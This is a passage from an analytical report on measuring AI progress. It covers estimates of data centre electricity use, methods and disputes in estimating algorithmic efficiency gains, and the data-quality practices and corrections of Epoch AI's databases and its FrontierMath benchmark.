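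Requested grid capacity overstates energy use even more. Researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, estimate that data centres use on average only about 50% of the grid capacity they request, because they need spare capacity for breakdowns and maintenance. Smith, Hubbard and colleagues (2026) project in *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* that American data centres will use 649 TWh in 2030. That is an average of 74 GW, but it would require about 148 GW of grid connections. Assuming constant full use of the requested capacity would therefore double the energy estimate.

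Estimating a facility's total energy use from that of its computing equipment also requires the average PUE, not the peak value. Google reported an average of 1.09 across its data centres in 2025, while the Uptime Institute, an industry body, found 1.44 for data centres of 30 MW or more. Smith and colleagues estimate that the US average fell from 1.55 in 2018 to 1.45 in 2024. The average fell mainly because more of the computing moved to efficient liquid-cooled facilities for AI, so it is weak evidence that older buildings improved. PUE also does not measure how much useful work the servers do. The energy used by idle servers counts as computing energy, so a building full of them can have an excellent PUE.

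### National and global electricity estimates

Smith and colleagues estimate national electricity use without looking at individual sites. They start from market researchers' figures for servers shipped each year and use an average lifetime, five years for AI servers, to work out how many are still running. They multiply the number of each type by its average power draw, add storage and networking equipment, and multiply by PUE. The average power of a server is:

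average power = working power × utilization + idle power × (1 − utilization)

Utilization here means a server's average workload over the year as a share of its maximum. For example, a server rated at 10 kilowatts might draw 8 when working and 2 when idle. At 20% utilization it would average 3.2 kilowatts, half of it used while idle. If idle power were 3 kilowatts and utilization 30%, the average would be 4.5 kilowatts, or 41% more electricity for the same hardware.

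Smith and colleagues have little measured data on utilization or idle power for servers that answer users' requests. The laboratory's 2024 report assumed 40% utilization for these servers. Industry experts then suggested the true figure was much lower, and the new report assumes utilization will reach only 20% by 2030. Raising both utilization and idle power to 30% increases projected electricity use in 2030 from 649 to 782 TWh, the largest effect of any single scenario in the report. Combining all the uncertainties gives a range of 521 to 843 TWh.

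The shipment figures are uncertain too. The report's data include about 5.1 million GPUs shipped to American data centres in 2024, mostly H100s and H200s. Even half of that total would nearly equal the 2.67 million H100s and H200s that Epoch AI estimates Nvidia sold worldwide. The report also counts all shipments worldwide of custom chips, such as Google's TPUs, as American because there are no data on how many went elsewhere.

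For 2024, the last year based on historical data, Smith and colleagues estimate that US data centres used 192 TWh, or 4.7% of the country's electricity. They put growth from 2023 at 14%, which implies that they have cut their 2023 estimate to about 168 TWh, from 176 TWh in the laboratory's 2024 report. The Congressional Research Service's *Data Centers and Their Energy Consumption* (2026) still uses the older figure, and comparing it with the 2024 estimate would wrongly give growth of 9%.

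The International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body, publishes the best-known global series. Its *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* puts data centre electricity use at 485 TWh in 2025, up 17% in a year, and projects 950 TWh for 2030. The IEA's method is broadly similar to the laboratory's, but in 2025 it projected that data centres in the United States would use about 430 TWh in 2030, a third less than the laboratory's figure. Smith and colleagues say the gap shows how sensitive such forecasts are to assumptions about chip and server shipments. Combining the laboratory's US figure with the IEA's world figure would put the US share of global data centre electricity use at 68% in 2030, compared with about 45% in the IEA's own projections from 2025.

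The US Energy Information Administration (EIA), the government's energy statistics agency, models electricity use by type of building. EIA estimates that servers used about 7% of the commercial sector's electricity in 2025 and projects that they will use 446 to 818 TWh in 2050. These figures leave out cooling. The laboratory's main projection is that servers alone will use about 425 TWh in 2030, which is close to EIA's lowest projection for 2050.

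| Estimate | What it counts | Recent value | Projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smith and colleagues | All US data centres except cryptocurrency mining | 192 TWh in 2024 | 649 TWh in 2030 (521–843) |
| IEA | All data centres worldwide | 485 TWh in 2025 | 950 TWh in 2030 |
| EIA | US servers, without cooling | 7% of commercial-sector electricity in 2025 | 446–818 TWh in 2050 |
| Epoch AI's sites | 96 AI data centres, at 60–80% of capacity | 103–137 TWh a year at late-2026 capacity | None |

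### Why totals for data centres and for AI differ

Most data centre equipment isn't for AI. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation points out in *Information is Power* (2026) that the laboratory's definition of a data centre covers small business server rooms and telecommunications sites as well as the huge campuses in the news. Smith and colleagues estimate that 30.9 million servers were running in the United States in 2024, of which only 4.2 million had AI chips.

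Even for a single total, the AI share depends on what counts as AI use. In the laboratory's main projection for 2030, AI servers use 55% of all data centre electricity. This share excludes the electricity needed to cool them. Smith and colleagues expect an average PUE of 1.136 at AI facilities, and including that overhead raises the share to about 62%.

The IEA reports that electricity use by "AI-focused data centres" rose 50% in 2025. It also uses satellites to track "AI factories", its term for cutting-edge data centres designed specifically for AI, and finds that their capacity more than tripled in 18 months, a rate of at least doubling each year. The second rate covers capacity at only the newest kind of site, so using it for AI's electricity consumption would greatly overstate the growth.

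### Rules that require operators to report

The United States has no national count of data centre electricity use based on reports from operators. EIA knows how much electricity the country uses and expects that use to grow by 2% in both 2026 and 2027, driven by data centres and manufacturing (Walton, 2026, *Solar generation expected to grow 21% this year, 18% in 2027*). To separate data centres' use from manufacturers', it needs data from individual sites. In March 2026 it began voluntary pilot surveys in Texas, Washington state and the area around Washington, DC, where it had identified 196 companies running data centres (EIA, 2026).

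On 27 November EIA proposed an annual national survey of every data centre with at least 1 MW of IT capacity. Voltgrid News' *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (2026) reports that the agency expects about 1,400 responses a year, each taking nearly nine hours to prepare. The first survey would run in 2027 and cover 2026, and EIA would publish only aggregate figures. In an April letter to Senator Elizabeth Warren, which her office published as EIA (2026), EIA administrator Tristan Abbey wrote that the agency planned to make a national survey mandatory. The November notice doesn't specify whether responses would be mandatory. It also doesn't list the questions, so it isn't clear whether the results will separate AI from other computing.

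According to the law firm DLA Piper, the European Union already requires operators of data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of IT power to submit figures by 15 May each year, with the first due by 15 September 2024. The European Commission collects energy and water data in a central database and publishes aggregates. However, Techzine's *New EU rules stall due to lack of data center data* reports that many operators did not have sufficient or accurate figures in the first round.

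The Brussels Times' *EU eyes tighter control on data centre power as demand surges* (2026) reports that in September 2026 the Commission proposed public labels for individual data centres, with the first due in 2027. Linklaters' *Sustainability labelling for European data centres* (2026), a law firm's summary of the July draft, describes grades from A, for a PUE of 1.15 or less, to G, for one above 1.90, and a separate grade for water use. The grades are based on ratios, so adding them up wouldn't show how much electricity the sites use.

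The draft also moves the point where operators measure the energy used by computing equipment from the power distribution unit to the server rack. This should raise PUE values, because measuring at the rack leaves out the electricity lost between the two points, which makes the computing figure smaller and the ratio larger. Linklaters instead expects PUE values to improve, which would mean a lower ratio. The effect is probably small, but it would break the series, so an analyst comparing PUE before and after the change would need to adjust for it.

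## Measuring progress in algorithms

Unlike chips and electricity, a better training method has no physical quantity to measure, so researchers can only compare how much computing the old and new methods need to reach the same result. They usually have to infer the figure for the old method, because nobody trains a 2012 design on a 2026 budget.

The standard measure is the compute-equivalent gain. If the old method reaches a result with *C* operations and the new one reaches it with *C*/*f*(*C*), the gain is *f*(*C*). With a gain of 4, a result that used to take 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP now takes 10²⁴. The notation allows the gain to differ between small and large training runs, though most studies assume a single number. Multiplying a model's training compute by the gain gives its effective compute, which is the compute the old method would have needed to match the model.

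Most estimates of "algorithmic progress" also include better training data, because outsiders can rarely separate the two.

### Re-running methods to a fixed target

The most direct approach is to train old and new designs to the same score and compare how much computation each needs. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, used the score of AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition model, as the target. In their own training run, AlexNet's top five guesses included the right label for 79.1% of test images from ImageNet, a standard photo collection. They then trained later designs, mostly from public code, until each matched that score. They calculated the computation each design used by multiplying the operations per image by the images per epoch and the number of epochs.

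EfficientNet-b0, from 2019, needed 22 times fewer epochs than AlexNet and half as many operations per epoch, so it needed 44 times less compute overall. This means the compute required halved about every 16 months. GoogLeNet was 4.3 times more efficient than AlexNet even though it needed about 2.6 times as many operations per epoch, because it needed 11 times fewer epochs.

Even this method involves choices that affect the result. AlexNet had reached 78.8% after 62 of its 90 epochs, and stopping there would have reduced the measured gain from 44-fold to 30-fold. Hernandez and Brown also changed how the size of the training adjustments shrank over time, which often raised the measured efficiency of newer models two- to fourfold. The measured gain also depends on the task. In translation, the transformer used 61 times less compute to match a system from three years earlier.

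The method also leaves out the gain from doing something for the first time. No earlier system had matched AlexNet, so there was nothing to compare it with, and the 44-fold figure excludes its advance over older methods. For this reason, Hernandez and Brown thought their figure was probably too low.

"Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks" multiplied a 25-fold efficiency gain up to 2018 by the 300,000-fold rise in training compute that OpenAI had reported, to estimate that effective compute had grown 7.5 million-fold. This assumes that a gain measured on a model as small as AlexNet also holds for far larger training runs.

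### Fitting an equation to published models

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, avoided most of the retraining by using results that others had published. Their measure of performance was loss, which is lower the better a model predicts the next token. They started from a known relationship between loss *L*, the number of parameters *N* and the number of training tokens *D*:

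*L* = *E* + *A* / *N*^α + *B* / *D*^β

*E* is the loss that even a perfect model would have, and *A*, *B*, α and β are constants. To add progress, they assumed that better methods make each parameter and each token count for more, by a constant factor every year. With *t* for the years since a reference date, the equation becomes:

*L* = *E* + *A* / (*N* × e^(*at*))^α + *B* / (*D* × e^(*bt*))^β

Compute is roughly 6*ND*, so the rates *a* and *b* add, and the compute needed for a given loss halves every ln 2 / (*a* + *b*) years. If *a* were 0.3 and *b* were 0.7, it would halve every 8.3 months. The paper's preferred version leaves out *E*, which could not be estimated reliably from the data and made little difference to the halving time.

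The researchers collected more than 400 models tested on three standard text collections, WikiText-103, WikiText-2 and Penn Treebank. About 231 of the models, from 2012 to 2023, had all the data the equation needs. The main analysis used at most three models from any one paper, which excluded about 50 of these. The researchers chose among about 90 versions of the equation by checking how well each predicted the results of models left out of the fit.

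In the preferred version, the compute needed to reach a given loss halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. This is equivalent to a 2.7-fold fall each year, with an interval of 1.8-fold to 6.3-fold. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) still gives almost the same range, two- to sixfold, citing a 2024 study.

The best-known number from this work, a 22,000-fold gain, is an extrapolation. Ho and colleagues calculated it for 2014 to 2023, though later papers often date it to 2012–2023, the period of the dataset. At 8.4 months per halving, a gain of that size takes about ten years. Over the same ten years, the ends of the interval would give gains of roughly 300-fold and 100 million-fold. Ho and colleagues did not observe even a 10,000-fold gain anywhere in their data, and they warned that some innovations may work only at certain scales.

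### Putting benchmarks on one scale

Developers now judge their models by benchmarks, most of which become too easy within a few years. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, got around this by placing models and benchmarks on one scale:

score = σ(α × (*C* − *D*))

Here *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. The function σ(*x*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*x*)) turns the result into a score between 0 and 100%. A model scores 50% when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. Two models can be compared even if they never took the same test, as long as results from other models link the tests they did take.

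They fitted the equation to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. The scale has no natural zero or unit, so they set the difficulty of WinoGrande, a common-sense test, to 0 and its slope to 1. The original GPT-4 then has a capability of 1.60, and GPT-5 at its high setting has 2.65. The equation predicts WinoGrande scores of 83% and 93% for the two models, which are hard to tell apart. On a benchmark with a difficulty of 2.65 and the same slope, it predicts 26% and 50%.

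The best models improved by about 0.55 units a year, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 0.67. Epoch AI publishes a rescaled version with newer data as the Epoch Capabilities Index. In September 2026, Epoch AI's *AI software progress* page ranked GPT-6 Astra first with 166, ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 with 164. A single score does not show which kinds of task a model is better or worse at. Claude models, for example, did better than the 2025 fit predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that uses images.

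To get from capability to algorithmic progress, Ho and colleagues assumed that capability rises in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute *F*:

*C* = *k* × ln *F* + *b*

The slope *k* measures the benefit of more compute, and *b* measures the quality of the methods and data. Estimates of *k* within families of Llama models, whose members differ in size but share a training recipe, averaged 0.168. With that slope, *b* rose by 0.297 a year among frontier models, so the compute needed for a given capability fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168) ≈ 6 a year.

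| Family used for the slope | *k* | Yearly fall in compute needed (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.18 | 5-fold (2–10) |
| Llama 2 | 0.20 | 4-fold (1–10) |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.12 | 20-fold (7–50) |

The headline rate therefore depends on slopes from only three families of four models each. With a lower *k*, compute accounts for less of the improvement and better methods account for more. Ho and colleagues distrusted the Llama 3.1 result but had no strong reason to drop it. Estimating *k* from all models with known compute instead gave rates of 2.7- to 3.5-fold, while an ordinary regression on compute and release date gave 20-fold.

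They also tracked the models that reached a given capability with the least training compute, which gave estimates of progress from twofold to 400-fold a year. This method fails over short periods. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, with similar performance and about a fifth of the training compute. A fivefold gain every month would compound to 5¹², or about 244 million-fold, in a year.

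### The problem with observational data

Both regressions use models that developers chose to build. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, argues that this can bias the results badly. The 2024 equation assumes that all developers have equally good methods in any given year, but some have better methods than others, and developers probably decide how much compute and data to use after seeing how well their methods work.

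The bias could go either way. If developers with better methods also use more data, the regression attributes the methods' effect to the data and underestimates progress. But a developer with much better methods might outperform others with a modest amount of data and see no reason to use more. The regression then underestimates the effect of data and overestimates progress.

Whitfill's evidence for the second case is the exponent β, which measures how much adding data helps. Controlled experiments put β at about 0.37, but the 2024 regression put it at about 0.04. The rate of progress in using data is estimated by dividing by β, so to a first approximation the estimate is about nine times too high. Whitfill stresses that the exponents could differ for many other reasons. Ho and colleagues attributed the difference to the scale of the models in their dataset.

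Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) describe the correction in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* as roughly an order of magnitude. It applies to the growth rate, so its effect compounds. If the whole rate were nine times too high, the halving time would be 76 months, and the 22,000-fold gain would shrink to about threefold, not to the 2,400-fold that results from dividing the gain itself by nine.

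Whitfill also ran a simulation with the real dataset sizes and dates and a true rate of 45% a year. The regression estimated only 16.5% when the quality of developers' methods had a correlation of 0.5 with the amount of data they used, and 93% when the correlation was −0.5. The exact numbers depend on how much developers are assumed to differ, but either error would be large.

Anson Ho, the first author of both regression studies, replied in a February 2026 Epoch AI newsletter, *The least understood driver of AI progress*. Ho accepted that the assumption of equal developers was "clearly false" and called Whitfill's argument "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal". The newsletter also reports that Whitfill found a bug in the 2024 code, which made little difference, and that updated data widened the interval to between 1.5-fold and 64-fold a year.

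Ho still thinks progress of several-fold a year is likely, because different approaches all suggest this. Ho also cites gpt-oss-20b, a small OpenAI model that was trained with the same compute as GPT-3 but does much better on a knowledge test, which suggests a two- to fivefold yearly gain. The agreement among approaches is weaker evidence than it looks, because nearly all of them use published models and could share the bias Whitfill describes.

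The Llama slopes avoid part of the problem, because models with the same recipe can't differ in the quality of their methods. Another partial remedy is to estimate a separate level of efficiency for each major developer. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) did this in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, using a regression on 809 models scored on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning. They found that matching a given score took 7.5 times less compute in the last part of the study period than in the first. That is about 3.5-fold a year, measured between the midpoints of those two parts.

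Their results support Whitfill's premise. Among models from the same developer, after allowing for release date, a model at the 90th percentile used compute 41 times as efficiently as one at the 10th. A fixed level for each developer can't account for that variation, so some bias could remain.

### Taking a modern model apart

Gundlach and colleagues asked which inventions could account for a 22,000-fold gain in training efficiency. They ran ablations, replacing one component of a model with an older version and retraining the model. They used a transformer with only 3.6 million parameters and measured how much compute each version needed to reach a loss of 5.3.

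No single component made much difference. A newer activation function, which transforms signals between layers, gave a 1.17-fold gain, and a newer way of encoding word order gave a 1.44-fold gain. The best optimizer, the rule for adjusting parameters, gave a 1.67-fold gain over an older one. Normalization keeps signals at a steady size, and applying it before the attention step instead of after gave a 1.87-fold gain.

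The gains also overlapped. If the separate gains simply multiplied, the modern transformer would be 21.7 times as efficient as an LSTM, an older design that reads text one token at a time, but the measured figure was 7.9. For four changes made since the first transformers, the predicted gain was 3.55 times and the measured gain was 1.33 times. This may be because an old component does worse in a modern model, whose other parts don't suit it, than it did in its own time. Combining the gains that separate papers claim would therefore overstate progress.

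Some improvements were too hard to test at this size, so Gundlach and colleagues used estimates from other studies: about twofold for mixture-of-experts designs, threefold for better data and 1.6-fold for better ways of splitting text into tokens. Multiplying these by the measured 7.9-fold gain gives a total of about 76-fold. The 22,000-fold figure is nearly 300 times larger.

### Gains that grow with scale

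Their explanation for the shortfall is that the most important gains grow with compute. They trained LSTMs and transformers at a range of sizes and found that loss, after subtracting the part no model can remove, fell as *C*^−0.067 for LSTMs and *C*^−0.093 for modern transformers. Setting the two losses equal gives the form of the gain:

*f*(*C*) ∝ *C*^(1 − 0.067/0.093) ≈ *C*^0.28

Each tenfold increase in the LSTM's compute therefore makes the transformer's advantage 1.9 times larger. If the exponents were equal, the power would be zero and the gain would be the same at every scale. Older and newer transformers had nearly equal exponents, 0.089 and 0.093.

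The second gain that grows with scale came from dividing compute better between model size and data. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI advised putting most extra compute into larger models. In 2022 the Chinchilla study found that parameters and data should grow at the same rate. Following the older advice wastes little compute in small training runs but more in large ones.

Extrapolated to a typical notable model of 2023, trained with 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, the switch from LSTMs to early transformers is worth 352-fold, the Chinchilla correction 3.7-fold and everything else about 2.6-fold. The total is about 3,360-fold. Because gains multiply, their shares have to be calculated from logarithms:

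ln(352 × 3.7) / ln(3,360) = 7.17 / 8.12 ≈ 88%

This confirms the published figure that the two changes that depend on scale account for 88% of the 3,360-fold gain Gundlach and colleagues reconstructed. The same two changes would account for 72% of the 22,000-fold gain.

They put the remaining gap at 6.5-fold, but the two totals cover different lengths of time. Theirs grows 2.1-fold a year for 11 years, while the 22,000-fold total represents about ten years at the 2024 study's preferred rate. At that rate, 11 years would give a total of about 54,000-fold and a 16-fold gap.

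The 3,360-fold estimate is very uncertain. Changing the difference between the two exponents by 25% in either direction gives a range of 485-fold to 35,860-fold, even when the curves are held in place at 10¹⁶ FLOP. An earlier version of the paper put the total at 6,930-fold, which *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) still quoted in October. Epoch AI's newsletter objected that the earlier version extrapolated across five orders of magnitude of compute, over which the effect of scale might change. There is good evidence that transformers gain more from extra compute than LSTMs at the sizes tested, but how much more they gain at the frontier is still a guess.

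### Why one yearly rate is incomplete

If the gains from new algorithms depend on scale, part of the apparent progress in algorithms over time comes from growth in compute. A developer that adopted the transformer in 2017 and then changed only the size of its models, training larger ones each year, would have seen its advantage over LSTMs rise every year.

The measured rate of progress depends on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of ever-larger mixture-of-experts transformers. The efficiency gain of these models over LSTMs grows about 63% a year, but their gain over ordinary transformers stays at twofold, a growth rate of zero.

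The gain from better algorithms also depends on the amount of compute. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that for training runs of 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total gain since the LSTM could be only 20-fold, or about 1.3-fold a year. That is less than the 32-fold hardware improvement that Moore's law would give over a decade. A university group training small models has benefited much less from a decade of new methods than a frontier developer has.

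Forecasters who extrapolate a past rate therefore also assume that compute will keep growing. If it stopped, gains of this kind would stop growing too, even if researchers remained as inventive. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, published in August 2026, treats scale dependence as only weak evidence against inferring future progress from the past.

### The estimates in 2026

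Published rates still range from less than twofold to about 60-fold a year:

| Source | What is compared | Yearly fall in compute needed |
|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | AlexNet-level image recognition, 2012–2019 | 1.7-fold |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Loss on standard texts, 2012–2023 | 2.7-fold (1.8–6.3) |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Loss against an LSTM, at 2023 compute | 2.1-fold |
| Mertens and colleagues | MMLU-Pro score, shared progress across developers | 3.5-fold |
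| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Capability across many benchmarks | 6-fold (1–50) |

The highest figure comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, a December 2025 analysis by Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. For each level of a capability index, Scher tracked the models that reached it with less training compute than any earlier model, then averaged the trends using subjective weights. These record-setting models reflect unusually efficient developers and models as well as general progress, so their trend is steeper than the trend for models on average.

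In data from Mertens and colleagues, shared progress was 7.5-fold, but the least compute that any major developer needed to reach a low MMLU-Pro score fell 50-fold, or about 8,000-fold with smaller developers included. This minimum is relevant to how soon a small developer could match today's best models, but the shared rate better indicates how much a typical developer's methods have improved.

The estimates also differ because the compute figures leave out some training. In distillation, a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one, called its teacher. DistilBERT kept 97% of its teacher's performance with about 3% of the compute, not counting the compute used to train the teacher. According to Epoch AI, reasoning training improved early reasoning models' results on some mathematics and science tests roughly as much as a tenfold increase in compute would have. Ho's best guess, with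 all training included, is tenfold progress a year, with an 80% interval of twofold to 50-fold. In *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*, a LessWrong discussion of Scher's estimate, one commenter considered 60-fold too high but threefold too low, since estimates based on pre-training leave out both distillation and post-training.

Estimates can also agree by coincidence. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, revised in February 2026, lists three estimates of the halving time: 8, 6 and 7½ months. The first is from the 2024 regression, and the second is a guess by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. The third is from *The Price of Progress* (2025), which removed the effects of competition and cheaper hardware and found that the price of running a model at a given level of performance fell about threefold a year. This third estimate measures progress in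 inference, which need not match progress in training.

The newest experiments separate the effect of data from that of model design. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, combined training recipes from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, an open model, with datasets from 2019 to 2025. The simplest reading of their result, which they call naive, is that most progress from 2019 to 2024 came from better data. Gundlach's finding in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* that progress is only about 1.6-fold a year when data and model size are held fixed fits this reading. This reading also suggests that the threefold allowance for data in the 76-fold total may be too small.

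### What data would narrow the range

Larger experiments would help most with scale dependence. The final experiments by Gundlach and colleagues took three days on eight V100 chips. Many laboratories could afford a single run of 10²¹ FLOP, which would take about 700 GPU-hours at the speed Meta achieved when training Llama 3.1 on H100s. LSTMs would run more slowly because they process tokens in order, and each model size would need several runs to find good settings. Such runs could still test whether the gap between the exponents persists at thousands of times the compute tested so far.

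Confirming the 352-fold gain directly would be much harder, because the old method needs the extra compute. An LSTM would need about 4.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or over three million GPU-hours at the same speed, to match an early transformer trained with 1.3 × 10²² FLOP. Researchers will probably always have to extrapolate the last part of the curve.

Experiments also remove the bias Whitfill describes, because the researcher rather than the developer decides how much compute each method gets. Ho and Whitfill jointly called for more such experiments in November 2025. Developers already run them before committing to a large training run. If they published the results, including how each gain changed with scale, outsiders would not have to repeat the work.

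Developers would help observational studies most by releasing several sizes of model trained with the same recipe and reporting the compute used for each. The 2025 capability scale had only three usable model families, all from Meta, and its central estimate of the rate of progress varied from fourfold to 20-fold depending on which family was used to calculate the slope. To estimate progress in post-training, researchers would also need developers to report post-training compute separately and say which larger models generated the training data.

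## Checking, correcting and publishing a dataset

Most people who use a growth rate will never estimate a model's training compute themselves, so they have to judge the rate by what its producer publishes with it. Nine practices help them do this, and each guards against a particular failure. The table applies these practices to Epoch AI's model database, with figures for November 2026 from *Records*, Epoch AI's guide to the database's fields.

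| Practice | Failure it guards against | Epoch AI's model database |
|---|---|---|
| Written definitions | People count different things under one name | Detailed, but some pages contradict each other |
| A source and a calculation for every record | Nobody can trace a wrong number to its cause | 99% of records have a link, 45% have notes |
| Stated uncertainty | Readers take a guess for a measurement | 95% have a confidence grade |
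| Public code | Programming errors go unnoticed | Available for some of the more complicated estimates |
| Open licence and download | Only the producer can analyse the data | Free to reuse with credit, in a file updated daily |
| Dated snapshots | Nobody can reproduce a result after the data change | None listed |
| Changelog | Readers mistake a revision for a change in the world | Three entries by May 2026, none about a model's figures |
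| Channel for corrections | Errors that users notice stay in the data | An email address |
| Comparison with independent data | All the records share an error | Possible for well-documented models |

### Following a record back to its source

Datasets need written definitions even for dates. When Epoch AI knows only the year of a model's release, it enters 1 July, and when it knows only the month, it enters the 15th. Someone who hadn't read this rule might think that many models were actually released on 1 July. Definitions also have to be consistent. In late 2026 Epoch AI's pages still gave conflicting citation thresholds for notable models and conflicting definitions of whether training compute includes fine-tuning.

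The record for Llama 2 70B, a 2023 model from Meta, shows how much a reader can check when the notes are good. The model's recorded training compute, 8.1 × 10²³ FLOP, is about midway between Epoch AI's estimates from hardware time and from counting operations. The hardware calculation in the notes multiplies operations per second by hours without the factor of 3,600 that converts hours to seconds, but the result is correct, so the error is only in how the calculation is written.

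The same record gives the model's utilization as 0.4191975017. Dividing 8.1 × 10²³ by the number of operations the chips could have performed at peak speed in their 1,720,320 GPU-hours gives the same number. Epoch AI therefore almost certainly calculated the utilization from its own compute estimate, which relied partly on an assumed utilization of 40%. An average of this column may partly reflect Epoch AI's assumptions rather than the efficiency of real training runs.

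Epoch AI's staff also check new entries. In its early-2024 guide, Epoch AI asked reviewers whether a model was much larger than its peers or used far more compute than other models from the same year, but didn't expect them to redo the whole calculation. Such checks mainly catch implausible numbers, like the 1.5 GW that Epoch AI first estimated for a Microsoft building. The guide also called for regular spot checks, and publishing their results would give users an error rate for the main fields.

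An independent estimate of the total can show how much a dataset is missing. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) compared the combined performance of more than 500 systems with estimates of chip production and sales, and concluded that its dataset covered 10–20% of existing capacity. Nobody has an equivalent total for AI models, so Epoch AI can't calculate what share of all models its database contains.

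### Entries filled in by a language model

Epoch AI's *Widespread adoption of new numeric formats took 3-4 years in past cycles* (2025) describes how Epoch uses a language model to fill in one field, the number format used in training. A script searches a model's technical report and public code for terms such as "fp16" and keeps 3,000 characters on either side of each match. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 extracts evidence about the format from these passages. It then chooses one label based on all the evidence, giving technical reports priority over code because developers may have changed the code since training.

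To test the script, the researchers labelled 194 entries by hand and found that it had got eight wrong, or 4%. Epoch AI's database documentation gives the same error rate for a test on 192 models. With so few errors, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 8%. Most of the mistakes occurred when the script had to infer the format from indirect clues, such as the chips available at the time. It sometimes gave a confident answer when the evidence was weak or contradictory.

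Missing labels are a bigger problem than wrong ones. The script found a format for only 272 of 837 notable models, leaving 565 without a label. At a 4% error rate, about 11 of the 272 labels would be wrong. The gaps aren't random, because developers of prominent recent models often publish few training details. Models near the frontier also tend to adopt new formats first, so a chart of the known formats could make 8-bit training look rarer than it is, even if every label were correct.

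### What the changelog leaves out

As of May 2026, the changelog for Epoch AI's model database had entries for June 2024, May 2025 and July 2025. They mostly describe changes to the documentation and table layout, and they aren't enough to trace changes in the rules. The changelog omits the rise in the citation threshold for notable models. The May 2025 entry mentions a clarified criterion for frontier models without giving the old or new wording. It also mentions a new formula for training hardware's power draw, but not the old formula or how much the figures changed.

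None of the changelog entries records a change to an individual model's figures, although these change often. According to Epoch AI's *Database updates*, staff may add a compute estimate some time after they first enter a model, and citation counts update automatically every month. An old paper can pass 5,000 citations and make its model eligible as notable under the existing rules. If two people download the list of notable models released before 2024 a year apart, they could get different lists, and the changelog wouldn't show the reason.

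Epoch AI used to record more about changes to its data. The early-2024 guide has eight changelog entries covering seven months, and it describes a field for the date each row was last changed. The current changelog starts in June 2024, and the current list of fields does not include that date.

Dated snapshots would solve most of this, because a user could compare two of them and list every difference. In early 2024 Epoch AI was already saving a monthly copy for itself, so publishing old versions might take little extra work. For now, some past figures survive only in other people's work, such as the March 2026 figures in Malik's student report. Anyone who publishes a result from the database should post the file they used with the analysis. Epoch AI's Creative Commons Attribution licence allows this if they credit the source.

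Epoch AI follows better practice in its newer databases. It publishes a separate file for each wave of its polling and keeps the code for its chip sales estimates in a public repository. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) describes a dataset published with 90% intervals and every intermediate quantity in the calculation. The changelogs for chips and data centres also give dates, sizes and reasons for many revisions.

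### How published errors came to light

In April 2026 Epoch AI corrected its data on who owns AI chips. It had failed to subtract some of Oracle's Nvidia chips from the "Other" category, so it had counted them twice. The double counting had added about a million H100-equivalents, or 5%, to the world total. Epoch AI didn't explain in its changelog how it found the error, but the correction brought the total into line with its separate data on chip sales. Comparing two datasets that should have the same total is an easy way to find this kind of error.

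A January 2026 entry in Epoch AI's chip sales changelog describes an error that was harder to see because the estimate had looked consistent with Nvidia's count. While reorganising its code, Epoch AI found that the program had been using higher Nvidia prices for 2024 and 2025 than intended, which made the number of chips too low. Fixing the bug pushed the count of H100s and H200s above what Nvidia had apparently disclosed. Epoch AI then raised its price assumptions slightly, and the total hardly changed.

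Outside experts prompted other revisions. Their comments on Google's TPU chips led Epoch AI to raise its estimate of the chips' total computing power by 36% in the same update, but its estimate of their number by only 5%. In April an industry expert who knew Meta's Prometheus data centre pointed out that some of the buildings weren't for AI. Epoch AI then cut its estimate of the site's final capacity from 1.2 million to 1.0 million H100-equivalents.

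A much larger correction affected FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems that Epoch AI created with funding from OpenAI. On 11 May 2026 Epoch AI announced on its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and it promised new scores after a full human review. A month later it released a second version, described in its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026). Epoch AI had corrected 135 of the original 350 problems and removed 12, a total of 42%.

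In its early notice, Epoch AI warned users that the scores were unreliable before it knew how wrong they were. The first version is still available, so researchers can reproduce older results. But scores from the two versions aren't comparable. A model can lose a point for a correct answer if the answer key is wrong, so some of the difference between old and new scores may come from the corrections. Charts on other sites can also contain the old data. For example, an April 2026 archive copy of Our World in Data's *Share of FrontierMath problems solved correctly by AI models* (2026) shows results from before the correction.

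The errors went uncorrected for about a year and a half after Epoch AI announced the benchmark. Epoch AI keeps most of the problems secret so that developers can't train models on them, but this also prevents outsiders from finding mistakes. Even after the update, only 12 of the 338 problems were public. A reader found an error in one of the early public examples. The mathematician who wrote the problem confirmed that it contained a nonsensical formula, in a discussion of the LessWrong post *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*. A producer that has to keep its data secret needs to do more checking itself or give independent reviewers access under a confidentiality agreement.

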